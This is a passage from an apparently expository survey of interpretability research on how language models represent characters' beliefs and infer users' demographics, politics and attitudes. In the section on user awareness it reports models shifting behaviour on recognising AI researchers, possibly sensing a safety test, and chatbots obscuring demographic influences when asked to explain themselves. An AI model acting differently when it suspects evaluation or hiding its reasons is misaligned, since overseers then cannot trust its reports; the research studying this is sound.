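The persona is harder to hold fixed, because a complaint may well lower the model's view of itself and its view of the user's mood at once. Mediation analysis can handle several states together. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* uses a decomposition

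$$TE = DE + \sum_j IE_j + IE_\mu,$$

with one indirect effect for each state $j$ and a final term that makes the sum exact without assuming that the states are independent or come in a known order. Applied to hedging, it would give separate shares to the user's distrust, the persona's confidence and the planned tone. The shares are only as good as the directions, however, and three overlapping directions will divide the effect in a way that depends on how the researcher drew them.

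In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues applied mediation analysis to what chatbots infer about their users. They warn that measuring the behaviour requires reading subtle cues among confounding variables. A better design can sometimes avoid this problem. For example, Kumar and colleagues ran a trust game with a random device that had the same record as the partner but no mind.

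## Keeping track of what characters in a story believe

Researchers have traced a story character's belief about a plain fact, such as what is in a jug, in more detail than any other social belief. The story determines the right answer about what the character believes, and a small change to the story can alter that belief without changing the facts.

A barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. What does she believe the pitcher contains in each?

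If she saw the swap, she correctly believes it contains almond milk, but otherwise she still believes, wrongly, that it contains oat milk. Psychologists call the second version a *false-belief task*, and have used such tasks since the early 1980s to test whether children understand that other people can be wrong. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) describes an early experiment in which none of the children aged three to four answered correctly, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

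A model has to pass both versions to show that it is keeping track of what Noor believes. It could get every true-belief story right by always naming the milk that is really in the pitcher, or every false-belief story right by always naming the first milk mentioned. Either strategy would get every story of the other kind wrong.

### Probing for the character's belief

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave the small model Mistral-7B-Instruct stories like Noor's, each followed by a statement about the pitcher. There are four combinations:

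| Statement | Noor sees the swap | Noor doesn't see the swap |
|---|---|---|
| "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" | True, and Noor thinks it true | True, but Noor thinks it false |
| "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" | False, and Noor thinks it false | False, but Noor thinks it true |

They then trained linear probes on the output of each attention head at the last token. Probes for whether the statement was true did well at many heads, and the best, in layer 14, reached 97.8% accuracy. Probes for whether Noor would think it true did no better than chance at most heads. The best ten were all in layer 10 and reached 76–78%. A third kind of probe was trained to identify the correct cell of the table, and its best heads, in layers 12 to 16, reached 79%, compared with 25% by chance.

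These figures are only weak evidence that any single head represents Noor's belief. Noor accepts a statement if it is true and she saw the swap, or if it is false and she didn't. Suppose a head encodes only whether the statement is true and, separately, whether Noor saw the swap. A linear probe can't combine these two facts as the rule requires, but it can still get three of the four combinations right, which is 75%. The layer-10 heads beat that by one to three points. Zhu and colleagues tested them against a 75% baseline, and all ten exceeded it significantly, but the test relied on repeatedly re-splitting the same stories, which understates the uncertainty. The four-way probe needs only the two separate facts, because each of its classes is one combination of them. The probes do show clearly that the model has the information needed to work out Noor's belief.

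Steering gave larger effects. Zhu and colleagues pushed 16 heads along their probes' directions, in proportion to how much each head's activations normally vary along them. Mistral then answered multiple-choice questions about what the characters believed:

| Direction of the push | True-belief stories right | False-belief stories right | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
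| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards "the character thinks it true" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "it is true" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Towards "the character thinks it true, but it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

Pushing along the direction that should have represented the character's belief had almost no effect. The most effective direction came from the four-way probe and points to the case in which the character didn't see the change, so it may have worked by giving later layers the information that the character missed something. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B-Chat, the same kind of push mostly exchanged one kind of error for another. It raised false-belief accuracy from 47% to 74% but lowered true-belief accuracy from 73% to 63%, and the share of stories for which the model got both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%.

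The directions also worked on other material. Those taken from questions about belief raised Mistral's accuracy at predicting what a mistaken character would do next from 30% to 40%, and its false-belief accuracy on a set of differently written stories from 63.8% to 71.0%. In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2024), Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues followed up this work with 12 models and added control tasks for the probes. They found that representations of belief have structure but are brittle to changes in the prompt, and that a steering vector can correct some wrong answers.

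### How a model looks up a belief

Probes and steering show where a model holds relevant information, but not how it uses that information to reach an answer. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) identifies the steps in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. The paper's stories are simpler than Noor's. In one, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The instructions tell the model to answer "unknown" if a character has no belief about the container it is asked about.

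A model reads the story before it reaches the question, so it can't know which fact it will need. Prakash and colleagues found that it handles this much as a cloakroom does. An attendant pins half of a numbered ticket to a coat and gives the owner the other half, and later the two halves match. In a *lookback*, the half attached to the stored item is the *address*, the half that travels to where the model needs the item is the *pointer*, and the item itself is the *payload*. Attention is well suited to this. At each token, an attention head computes a vector called a query and compares it with a vector called a key at every earlier token. It attends to an earlier token $s$ in proportion to

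$$\exp\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors, and copies information from the tokens where this is largest. The pointer goes into the query and the address into the key.

Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model answers it in four steps.

1. It tags each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and "beer" are first, and Carla, the cup and "coffee" are second.
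2. It copies the tags of each character and object onto the drink that goes with them. "Coffee" then has the address "second character, second object", with the payload "second drink" beside it.
3. When the question arrives, it copies the tags for Carla and the cup to the last token, where they serve as a pointer. An attention head finds the matching address on "coffee" and brings back the payload, "second drink".
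4. That payload becomes a new pointer. A later head finds the drink tagged second and brings back the word "coffee".

Here is how the matching in step 3 could work, with invented numbers. "First" is (1, 0), "second" is (0, 1), and the character's tag comes before the object's. The address on "beer" is then (1, 0, 1, 0), and the address on "coffee" is (0, 1, 0, 1). The pointer for Carla and the cup is (0, 1, 0, 1). Its dot products with the two addresses are 0 and 2, so the head attends to "coffee". The pointer for Bob and the cup is (1, 0, 0, 1). Its dot products are both 1, so neither address matches better than the other, which is consistent with the answer "unknown".

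The evidence for these steps comes from activation patching, with 80 pairs of stories in each experiment. The most telling result concerns the last two steps. In the original story, the right answer is "coffee", the second drink. In the other story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the right answer is "tea", the first drink. When the researchers copied the last token's vector from the tea story into the coffee story after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, because the vector already contained the word itself. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer".

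"Beer" is the wrong answer in both runs, but it is what one would expect if the copied vector meant "first drink" and the model then looked up the first drink in the story it was reading. Copying the whole vector was enough to produce the effect, so the effect doesn't depend on a trained direction of the kind Makelov and colleagues warned about.

To test the binding step, Prakash and colleagues used two stories with the same sentences in opposite order. They replaced the model's vectors at "beer" and "coffee" in one story with its vectors at the same words in the other. This swapped the drinks' tags but not the words, and the model gave the wrong drink. The swap worked best at layers 33 to 38. Swapping the tags on the characters and objects also produced the wrong drink, at layers 20 to 34, but only when the researchers kept the vectors at the drinks fixed. Otherwise the new tags spread to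 both the address and the pointer, so the two still matched and the answer stayed right.

Some of the stories add that Bob can observe Carla's actions. Bob should then know about the coffee, so "unknown" is no longer the right answer when the model is asked what he thinks is in the cup. Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback for these stories. In it, the model forms a tag for the relation between the two characters at the sentence that states it, and later tokens use a copy of the tag to fetch information about Carla.

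They tested this by patching from a story in which the character can see into one in which the character can't. Patching the sentence about seeing changed the answer at layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. Between those ranges neither patch worked alone, but patching both together worked from layer 10 onwards. This pattern fits a lookup between layers 24 and 31, since changing only one of the two places would leave the lookup without a match. The researchers are less sure what the lookup retrieves. Blocking attention from the sentences about seeing to earlier parts of the story gave results that suggested it is Carla's tag, but they call this speculation.

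The same mechanism appeared in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. All three models handled three-character stories in which no character could see another, but none did so consistently when some characters could. Every patching experiment used stories about which the model had answered questions correctly, so the four steps describe how it reaches correct answers, and its wrong answers may arise differently.

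The restaurant stories are also limited because no character has a false belief. Bob either knows what is in the cup or has no idea. To study false beliefs, Prakash and colleagues used the collection that includes Noor's story, where they could repeat only some of the experiments. The layers were similar (33 to 51 for the last pointer, compared with 34 to 52 in the restaurant stories), but the model stored the tags along quite different directions. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, this counts against uniformity, because a direction found in one set of stories would not work in the other.

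### Outdated photographs and copied lists

The tags record who did what with which object, and a model could need such records for many tasks that don't involve minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, tested how much of the mechanism is specific to tracking beliefs. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one of the models in which Prakash and colleagues had found lookbacks.

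They compared three tasks with the same structure. In the first, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives on, Bob then moves the truck to Juniper Lane, and the question is where Alice would go to find it. In the second, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before Bob moves it, and the question is where the truck is in the photograph. The third is a short Python program in which `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of the list `a`, so later changes to `a` don't affect `b`. Each task also has a version in which nothing is out of date, because Alice sees the move, the photographer arrives after it, or the program uses `b = a`, which only gives the same list a second name, so `b` changes too.

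Psychologists have long used outdated photographs as a comparison for false beliefs. A region of the human brain called the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to these photographs. Many researchers take this as a sign that the brain has mechanisms for thinking about minds.

Sahin and colleagues patched each of the model's 1,920 attention heads separately, using activations from a paired prompt at the last token, and measured how far this moved the logits from one answer towards the other. Some pairs differed only in divergence, meaning whether the belief, photograph or list was out of date, with the two street names swapped to keep the right answer the same. Others differed only in the answer. On the belief task, the heads that responded to divergence were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and those that responded to the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. When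 both changed at once, the sum of the two sets of effects predicted the result with a correlation of 0.98 across heads.

The divergence heads were largely the same in all three tasks. Across all heads, the effects for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with those for photographs and at 0.87 with those for code. To find out whether the heads also carried the same signal, the researchers selected 22 divergence heads from the belief task and steered them along directions taken from each task. The table gives the shift in the answer logits as a percentage of the shift from the task's own direction:

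| Prompts | Belief direction | Photograph direction | Code direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photograph | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

A direction computed from photographs shifted answers about Alice's belief slightly more than one computed from beliefs did (23.2 logits against 20.9). Assigning the directions to the wrong heads removed nearly all of the effect. The directions plausibly share a general signal that something, such as a belief, photograph or list, no longer matches the world. What they share can't be about minds, since photographs and lists have none. The overlap is only partial, though, because the belief direction had about a third of the effect on code that code's own direction had.

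In the stories, the outdated location is always mentioned first, so the heads might just signal "give the first location". Sahin and colleagues tested this in code, where they could keep the answer's position fixed while changing whether the list was a copy. Patching the divergence heads still had about 89–99% of its usual effect. This is good evidence against the positional explanation in code, and indirect evidence against it in the stories.

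To see how the signal affects the answer, the researchers computed the average difference between the model's activations on false-belief and true-belief prompts after layer 41, just before 26 of the heads that retrieve the answer. They added four times this difference to the activations on prompts in which Alice's belief was true. Those heads then attended more to the old location than to the current one, and accuracy fell from 92.9% to 64.4%, whereas a random change of the same size lowered it to 85.8%. Undoing only the change to the heads' queries removed 58% of the shift in the logits, so much of the signal's effect comes from changing where these heads attend.

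Removing the signal had much less effect. Subtracting the same amount from false-belief prompts redirected attention to the current location, but accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 94.2%, about as much as with a random push. Some retrieval heads come before layer 42, so part of the retrieval may already have happened by then. Four times the natural difference is also a large amount, given that Ahmad and colleagues found that responses level off beyond the normal range.

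Sahin and colleagues suggest that their signal and the lookbacks are parts of one process, in which the signal selects the old or the current value and a lookback finds the word. This is plausible, but a story with only two locations makes it hard to tell a real pointer from a simple bias towards the older location. A better test would be a story in which Alice and Bob hold different false beliefs. If the signal only means "out of date", some other part of the model has to keep track of who believes what. The results also don't rule out circuits specific to belief elsewhere in the model. The stories are simple, and Sahin and colleagues note that on more varied stories written to be difficult, other researchers found accuracy as low as 9% for GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

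### The verb "think"

A single word can also make a model more likely to give the outdated answer. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 open models on 192 versions of the false-belief task, made from 12 scenarios. In one scenario, Ed leaves keys in the hall and Seana moves them to the study. The model completes either "Ed goes to get the keys from the…" or "Ed thinks the keys are in the…". Ed's belief is the same in both cases, so the verb should not change the answer.

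It made a large one. Across the 17 models, "thinks" improved accuracy when the character was wrong and reduced it when the character was right, with an interaction of 2.07 on the log-odds scale. OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, shows what was happening. From the accuracies that Kouwenhoven and colleagues report at the end of pretraining, one can work out how often each model chose the object's old location:

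| Model | "Goes", character missed the move | "Goes", character saw it | "Thinks", character missed the move | "Thinks", character saw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4% | 0% | 56% | 31% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 54% | 10% | 94% | 81% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 83% | 25% | 98% | 65% |

A perfect model would score 100% whenever the character missed the move and 0% whenever the character saw it. The word "thinks" raised the score in both cases. In the two larger models, it also reduced the effect of what the character saw, shrinking the gap between the two cases from 44 points to 13 in the 13B model and from 58 to 33 in the 32B model. Testing only false beliefs with "thinks" would have made both models look nearly perfect.

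The researchers suggest this is because people tend to say "Alex thinks Bo went to the store" when Bo may not have gone or didn't go, and "Alex knows" when Bo did go. A model trained on such text would learn that "thinks" often signals a belief that doesn't match the facts.

They then looked for an internal state behind the effect in the instruction-tuned 7B model. They computed a *think vector* by subtracting the last-token activations for the "goes" version from those for the "thinks" version, averaged over scenarios other than the one they were testing. They tried it at layers 8 to 16, and it worked best at layers 10 to 12. Adding it once to "goes" prompts raised accuracy when the character was wrong and lowered it when the character was right. Subtracting it did the opposite on both "goes" and "thinks" prompts. Adding it to "thinks" prompts about false beliefs, however, lowered accuracy,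 which was already near its ceiling.

A push towards the old location would produce most of these changes, whatever the character saw. The vector also contains every other difference between the two sentences, including their grammar, and the main comparison was with the unsteered model. The result is therefore good evidence that the verb works through a state that steering can affect, but it does little to show that the state represents anyone's mind. This verb can't explain the results from the truck stories, because the question there was where Alice would go. But the think vector might act through the same kind of divergence signal, and it would be fairly easy to compare the two in one model.

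### From a character's belief to a user's attitude

Of all this work, the lookback experiments give the most convincing evidence of a link between an internal state and an output, because a specific change to the state produced the wrong answer that the researchers had predicted. In the restaurant stories, the state also tracks a named character, as the ownership test requires. The divergence heads do less well on that test because they respond to photographs and lists in the same way as they respond to Alice.

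All the states here concern what someone takes to be true. A model could perhaps use the same mechanism to record that a user thinks the Suez Canal opened in 1896. The chatbot that hedges about the canal would need a state with different content, because distrust of the chatbot is an attitude, and a signal for outdated copies of facts wouldn't capture it. An opponent's type in a game, which a model has to infer from past moves, is also further from anything the story states outright.

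The outputs also differ. These prompts ask what a character believes or will do, but nobody asks the chatbot whether the user trusts it, so its estimate of that trust would have to change an answer about something else. Two of the studies measured side effects, mainly to check for damage. Zhu and colleagues found that their best push barely changed Mistral's scores on a broad test of knowledge (57.5% before, 57.7% after) and three language tests. In the study by Sahin and colleagues, adding the late-layer signal left the most likely next word the same on 98.7% of unrelated prompts, but when questions asked only where something was, it reduced the average probability of the right answer from 0.90 to 0.63. None of these experiments measured whether a belief about someone changes how a model hedges, apologises or refuses.

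The lookback suggests where to look for such an effect. A model that can retrieve earlier information does not need to carry a user's mood forward at every token. It could store a record of the mood at the complaint and retrieve it only when composing a reply, and attention may recall a person's emotion in this way. A probe on the last word of the canal question could then find no trace of the mood, even though the record affects the answer a few words later.

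## The chatbot's picture of its user: age, class and politics

A chatbot's estimate of its user's age or wealth could change its advice, even though it rarely has to state that estimate. In a 2024 demonstration, a user living in Boston asked Meta's Llama 2 chat model for the best way to get to Hawaii. The model answered that plenty of airlines offered direct or connecting flights. The researchers then steered its internal state towards representing a user of low socioeconomic status, leaving the conversation unchanged. The model now answered that there were no direct flights from Boston to Hawaii.

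### A dashboard for the user model

The demonstration was part of *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an attempt to show people the assumptions a chatbot makes about them, called its *user model*. The team had language models play users of different ages, genders, education levels and social classes, and trained linear probes on Llama 2's residual stream from these conversations. In *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2024), two senior members of the team, reported that a probe in the middle layers could tell upper-class from lower-class users with 97% accuracy.

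A dashboard beside the chat displayed the four estimates after every turn and let people change them. Changing an estimate steered the model along a probe's direction. The probes that read the user model best were not the best at steering it, so the team trained a second set for control. According to the project's web page, *Demo of our TalkTuner system*, steering the model more strongly towards "upper class" led it to recommend increasingly expensive cars and New York apartments.

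A steering test looks for this kind of proportional response, but a direction that simply favours expensive-sounding words would also raise the price. The Hawaii answer is harder to explain this way, because the two replies differ on a fact that has nothing to do with the user's income, but it is only one example.

Nineteen people then tried the dashboard. After six turns, its estimates of their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average, a respectable result for probes trained on role-play. Accuracy was lower for women (58.6%) than for men (70.4%). Both figures are below 78%, presumably because they include earlier turns. Eight participants said they were surprised that the chatbot had a user model and that the model was accurate. Some noticed that the chatbot gave women shorter and less detailed answers, which made them trust it less.

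### The user or the user's words

When a user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car", the probe classifies the user as wealthy, but it might be responding only to the name of the car. To check this, Viégas and Wattenberg used a list of brands from Kia to Rolls-Royce in three sets of messages, in which the car belonged to the user, the user's father, or a friend of someone called George. If the probe responds only to the brand, its estimate should be the same whoever owns the car. If it detects the user's class, a father's car should affect the estimate more than one owned by George's friend. Viégas and Wattenberg concluded from the results that the model forms an estimate of the user that goes beyond simple word associations.

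Single words can still move that estimate. *What gives you away* (2026), a forum post that replicated the probes, compared 520 pairs of messages that differed by one small edit. Adding a luxury term such as "five-star" changed the inferred class in 6 of 10 pairs, while adding a budget term such as "cheapest" changed it in only 1 of 16. An emoji also shifted the estimates of gender and class. Moving it to the middle of the message preserved 89% of the shift, so the effect wasn't just a disturbance of the last few tokens. These shifts could still reflect a belief about the user. Someone who asks for a five-star hotel is probably a little richer than average, and an estimate that shifts with an emoji may be a mistaken belief.

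Another approach is to train a probe on one kind of evidence and test it on another. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, trained probes on prompts that stated the user's demographics. The same probes then predicted demographics from names and occupations in four newer open models, including Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Memorised cue words can't explain this result, but stereotypes might, because a model that associates "nurse" with women could produce the same reading without attributing anything to the user.

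All of this concerns the link from the cue to the internal state. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, the 2025 workshop paper that followed the dashboard, Chen and colleagues studied several open models and measured both links of the chain. For the first, they deleted single words from users' messages and recorded how much each deletion changed the probe's estimate. They had few real conversations with users whose attributes they knew, so they trained on synthetic ones, which may exaggerate stereotypes. As a check, they applied the gender probes to Reddit comments by people who had reported their own gender. The probes were right 89.5% of the time. (The team dropped a non-binary category because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation.)

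For the second link, they edited the user model and collected replies to 120 requests. The edits had the same effect on the replies as stating the attribute in the prompt. This is good evidence that the edits resemble something the model does in normal use. However, people seldom state their social class, and a stated attribute may work differently from an inferred one.

Together the two measurements support a causal chain, but they don't show how much of a cue's influence passes through the user model. Measuring that would require a removal test, which resets the estimate of the user's class but leaves the mention of the Rolls-Royce in the conversation.

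### Film recommendations

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) had GPT-4o write matched five-turn dialogues for 50 scenarios. In one version, every user turn contained a hint of the user's race, gender or age, such as a cultural reference, a food or a hobby, but never named the group. In the other, neutral filler replaced the hints while the topics stayed the same. Each dialogue ended with a request for five films.

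Hints that the user was Black or a child significantly changed the recommendations of all five models tested, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters. Hints that the user was white changed none of them, perhaps because the models assume a white user by default. To measure the internal change, Yan and colleagues compared the activations $A$ at the last token of the request:

$$s = \frac{\lVert A_{\text{cued}} - A_{\text{neutral}} \rVert}{\lVert A_{\text{request alone}} \rVert}.$$

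They averaged $s$ over the layers where activation patching had located the cue's effect. Dialogues with a larger $s$ also tended to produce a larger change in the films. For hints of a Black user, the correlation between $s$ and the change in the films' plots ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 across the models. The highest correlation for any group was 0.87, for hints of an Asian user in Llama 3. For hints of a white user, the correlation never exceeded 0.34.

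The correlation alone is weak evidence of a belief. The reply starts from the vector at this last token, so a bigger difference there will usually mean a bigger difference in the output, whatever the vector represents. Removing the difference is a more informative test. In the three smaller models, Yan and colleagues averaged the difference over dialogues to get one direction per group, and projected it out while the model wrote. This often reduced the tailoring more than telling the model to ignore demographics did, and that instruction sometimes increased stereotyping. The models largely kept their scores on general benchmarks. When a dialogue hinted at two attributes, such as race and age, removing the influence of one while keeping that of the other worked only for some models and attributes.

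The dialogues used randomly chosen hints, so averaging mostly keeps what the hints have in common. That could be an estimate that the user is Black, or it could be the topic of Black culture, which would lead to similar films whoever was asking. Yan and colleagues don't claim that the model first infers an identity. Their design could test whether it does by attributing the hints to someone else, as with the Rolls-Royce, so that George's friend celebrates Kwanzaa.

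When dialogues contained two kinds of hint, the internal difference was close to a combination of the differences that each hint produced separately, but the recommendations changed 28–38% less than the sum of the separate changes. A list of five films has limited room for two sets of associations, which may explain some of that gap.

### What the model believes and what is true

Most of these probes are trained on the user's actual or intended attributes, which the model may get wrong. Holmov and colleagues distinguished who the user is from who the model takes the user to be. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation Transluce, turned this distinction into a training method. The method starts from the model's *revealed belief*, which is what its behaviour implies about the user. If someone asks what to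 wear to a friend's wedding and the model suggests a dress, the suggestion implies that the model takes the user to be a woman. A second language model judges many such replies and turns them into a probability for each possible value of the attribute.

Choi and colleagues then trained a decoder, a copy of the model under study that receives the original model's activations and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Researchers can ask it which nationality the model has inferred for the user, without first training a probe for nationality. The training data covered 74 attributes, such as how often the user exercises, and included only conversations in which the revealed belief matched the intended one. The researchers held back six attributes for testing.

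On real conversations, the decoder for Llama 3.1 8B identified the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief more often, 73% of the time, and predicted that belief better than a linear probe trained on users' actual gender. So the decoder seems to capture some of the model's mistakes as well as its correct guesses, as a measure of belief should. Asking was much less useful with the 70B model, which chose the user's actual gender from a list only 6% of the time, compared with 47% for its decoder.

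But the belief revealed depends on the request. When users asked for a story about themselves, Llama almost always made the main character female. Choi and colleagues found that asking for a Wikipedia infobox or an obituary worked better, and they kept only conversations in which both responses implied the same gender. They found no suitable requests for the other attributes or for the larger model.

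They also tested whether the decoded belief affects behaviour, by adjusting the activations until the decoder gave a different answer. The model's replies shifted to match the new answer much more when the decoder used every layer than when it used only a middle layer, although both decoders read the model's belief about the user about equally well. Because optimisation found these adjustments, the warning from Makelov and colleagues about trained directions applies here too.

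A separate experiment partly answers this worry. Without using the decoder, the researchers found 14 neurons that influence whether the model represents a user as being from France. When they increased these neurons' activations while the model processed the user's message, the model became more likely to write "France" as the user's country. The decoder's answer shifted the same way, although it hadn't been trained on such interventions. But neurons that merely promote the word "France" would produce the same result. The evidence would be more convincing if the same change made the model quote exchange rates in euros.

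### Adapting without saying so

A model may also recognise a particular person. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code puts the user's email address into the model's context. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026), another Transluce study, used this to present Claude with 280 different users: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people at the same organisations, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 invented members of the public. The tasks were unrelated to the user's identity.

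The names of the well-known AI people made Claude Sonnet 5 on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would. Invented people at the same organisations had a smaller effect in the same direction, which suggests that both the employer and the name matter. The effect was largest for a few people, including Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character. Her name lowered Sonnet 5's confidence by 5 points. It also lowered the confidence of 22 of 24 models from six families, and the drop was significant in 16 of them.

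In 14,066 trials, Claude's visible reasoning mentioned the user's identity only 118 times (0.84%), and the drop in confidence persisted when the researchers turned reasoning off. (For Sonnet, they could see only summaries of the reasoning.) Asking a chatbot to explain itself may not reveal this influence either. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban et al., 2025) found that a user's revealed race influenced chatbots' recommendations, but that the chatbots obscured this when asked.

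These results are a good reason to look at activations, which Zhong and colleagues did not do. Their experiments therefore don't show whether the effect comes from a representation of the person or from something the name suggests, such as a test of the model's safety.

### The partisan direction

Many users would rather a chatbot did not infer their politics. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B represents an author's political party, using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. When asked directly for the party of a tweet's author, the model was right 64.4% of the time. Tam then trained probes on the activations at the last token of each tweet, and the probe at layer 18 reached an AUC of 0.945.

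AUC stands for "area under the curve", but it has a simpler meaning. Pick one Republican tweet and one Democratic tweet at random. The AUC is the probability that the probe gives the Republican one the higher "Republican" score:

$$\text{AUC} = P(\text{score}_R > \text{score}_D).$$

Suppose three Republican tweets score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two Democratic tweets score 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a Republican tweet with a Democratic one, and the Republican tweet scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC isn't directly comparable with accuracy because it needs no cut-off. A model that ranks tweets well but labels too many of them "Democrat" would have a high AUC and a low accuracy.

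In the earliest layers, the AUC was only 0.53 to 0.70. Tam takes the later rise as a sign that the model forms an abstract political representation. But part of the rise occurs because the vector at the last token contains little besides that token until attention has gathered the earlier words, and the end of a tweet rarely indicates a party. A classifier that counts words in the whole tweet would show how much of the 0.945 can be explained by vocabulary alone.

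Tam also used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into 32,768 learned features, with 64 active at a time. Five of the ten features with the most weight in predicting party had recognisable political content. One responded to attacks on the administration over taxes, immigration, censorship and energy, and the 30 tweets that activated it most were all Republican. Another responded to voting rights, and its top 30 tweets were all Democratic. A third responded to hostile rhetoric from either side, and its top 30 were split 16 to 14 between the parties. So the partisan direction looks like a collection of talking points, which are properties of the text.

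Tam then steered the model along the probe's direction as it responded to 150 prompts, pushing by 15–30% of the activation vector's length. When pushed left, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for a fairer system. Pushing it right produced the phrase "a nightmare for taxpayers", attributed to a real Republican congressman who, as far as Tam could find, never said it. Steering also changed the answers to some questions that weren't explicitly political. Asked for the best places to move to, the model suggested Austin and Portland when pushed left, and Oklahoma City and Tulsa when pushed right. Its advice on cars and home energy showed no political change.

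Even some of the published examples went against the intended direction. A leftward push on adding seats to the Supreme Court led the model to invent a quotation in which Barack Obama called the idea a grave threat to democracy. A rightward push on repealing Obamacare produced a warning about costs for people with pre-existing conditions. Braun's work on steering that reverses gives reason to expect some cases like these, so it matters what share of the 150 prompts produced a shift in the intended direction. Comparing the results with pushes of the same size in random directions would show how much of the change is specific to party.

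Tam concludes that the model infers its user's politics and answers accordingly, but none of Tam's experiments varied the politics of a user. The probe identifies the party of whoever wrote a tweet, and the steering changes the opinions in text that the model writes itself. Both results would follow if the direction represented the political voice of a text, without any estimate of the reader. Setting the author type in Andreas's toy encyclopedia had the same kind of effect.

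The model could still hold a belief about the user's politics, and that belief could affect its answers by changing the voice it adopts. Steering the voice directly bypasses that belief. To isolate the belief, a researcher could have Republican and Democratic users each ask for help with speeches for both parties. An internal state that represents the user should match the user's party even when a Republican wants a speech for a Democrat, whereas a state that represents the voice should match the party the speech is for.

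The next step would be to patch the user state between two conversations that end with the same question, such as whether to raise the minimum wage. A model that represents its user as a Republican might argue against an increase, or it might argue for one more carefully because a Republican is likely to disagree. Only the first response would fit Tam's picture of a mirror, but either would show that the model's belief about its user affects what it writes.

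## Perceived trust, hostility and intent of the user

If a chatbot hedges in an answer about the Suez Canal after a user insults it, it might be reacting to the user's attitude towards it, which is hard to infer from the user's age, wealth or politics. The closest work on such attitudes is Belief Self-Distillation, a method that Holmov and colleagues introduced in September 2026. It extracts a model's beliefs about 13 attributes of the user, five of which are demographic. Four others are the user's trust in AI (sceptical or trusting), tolerance of AI errors (low or high), style of interaction (transactional, conversational or hostile) and intent (benign or adversarial). The remaining four are the user's emotional state, complexity of reasoning, preferred kind of evidence, and whether the user wants truth, confirmation or material to persuade others.

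These attributes would describe the annoyed canal user quite well. The results show that models carry information about these attributes and that editing this information changes the models' answers about the user, but not that a model represents distrust separately from bad intent.

### Learning a state from the model's own answers

No record exists of what a model believes about its user, so Holmov and colleagues ask the model a multiple-choice question after a conversation, such as whether the user's intent is "good-faith" or "abusive". They then read off the probability the model gives to each answer letter. Models often favour particular letters, so the researchers ask at least four versions of the question with the options in different positions and average the results. For a conversation $c$ and an attribute $a$, this gives a probability distribution $b_a(c)$, for example 70% sceptical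 and 30% trusting.

The researchers then take two copies of the model, a *teacher* and a *student*, and keep the parameters of both fixed. The teacher reads the conversation but gets no question. A *read map* $A$ compresses its activation at the last token from 4,096 numbers to 128:

$$v(c) = A\,h_{\text{teacher}}(c).$$

The student gets the question but never sees the conversation. A *write map* $B$ turns the 128 numbers back into a full-length vector and adds it to the student's activation at the same layer:

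$$\tilde{h}_{\text{student}} = h_{\text{student}} + B\,v(c).$$

The student now answers the question, which gives a second distribution, $\hat{b}_a(c)$. Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$, so as to minimise the average *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far the student's distribution is from the target:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{c,a}\left[\sum_k b_{a,k}(c)\,\log\frac{b_{a,k}(c)}{\hat{b}_{a,k}(c)}\right].$$

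Here $k$ runs over the possible values of the attribute. Suppose the target is 70% sceptical and the student starts at 40%. The divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.6), or about 0.18. If training brings the student to 65%, the divergence falls to about 0.006.

Everything the student learns about this particular user has to pass through those 128 numbers. This method has to find information that the model itself can use to produce an answer, while an ordinary probe only has to find information that a researcher can decode. After training, researchers can read the 128 numbers with probes, or edit them and write them back.

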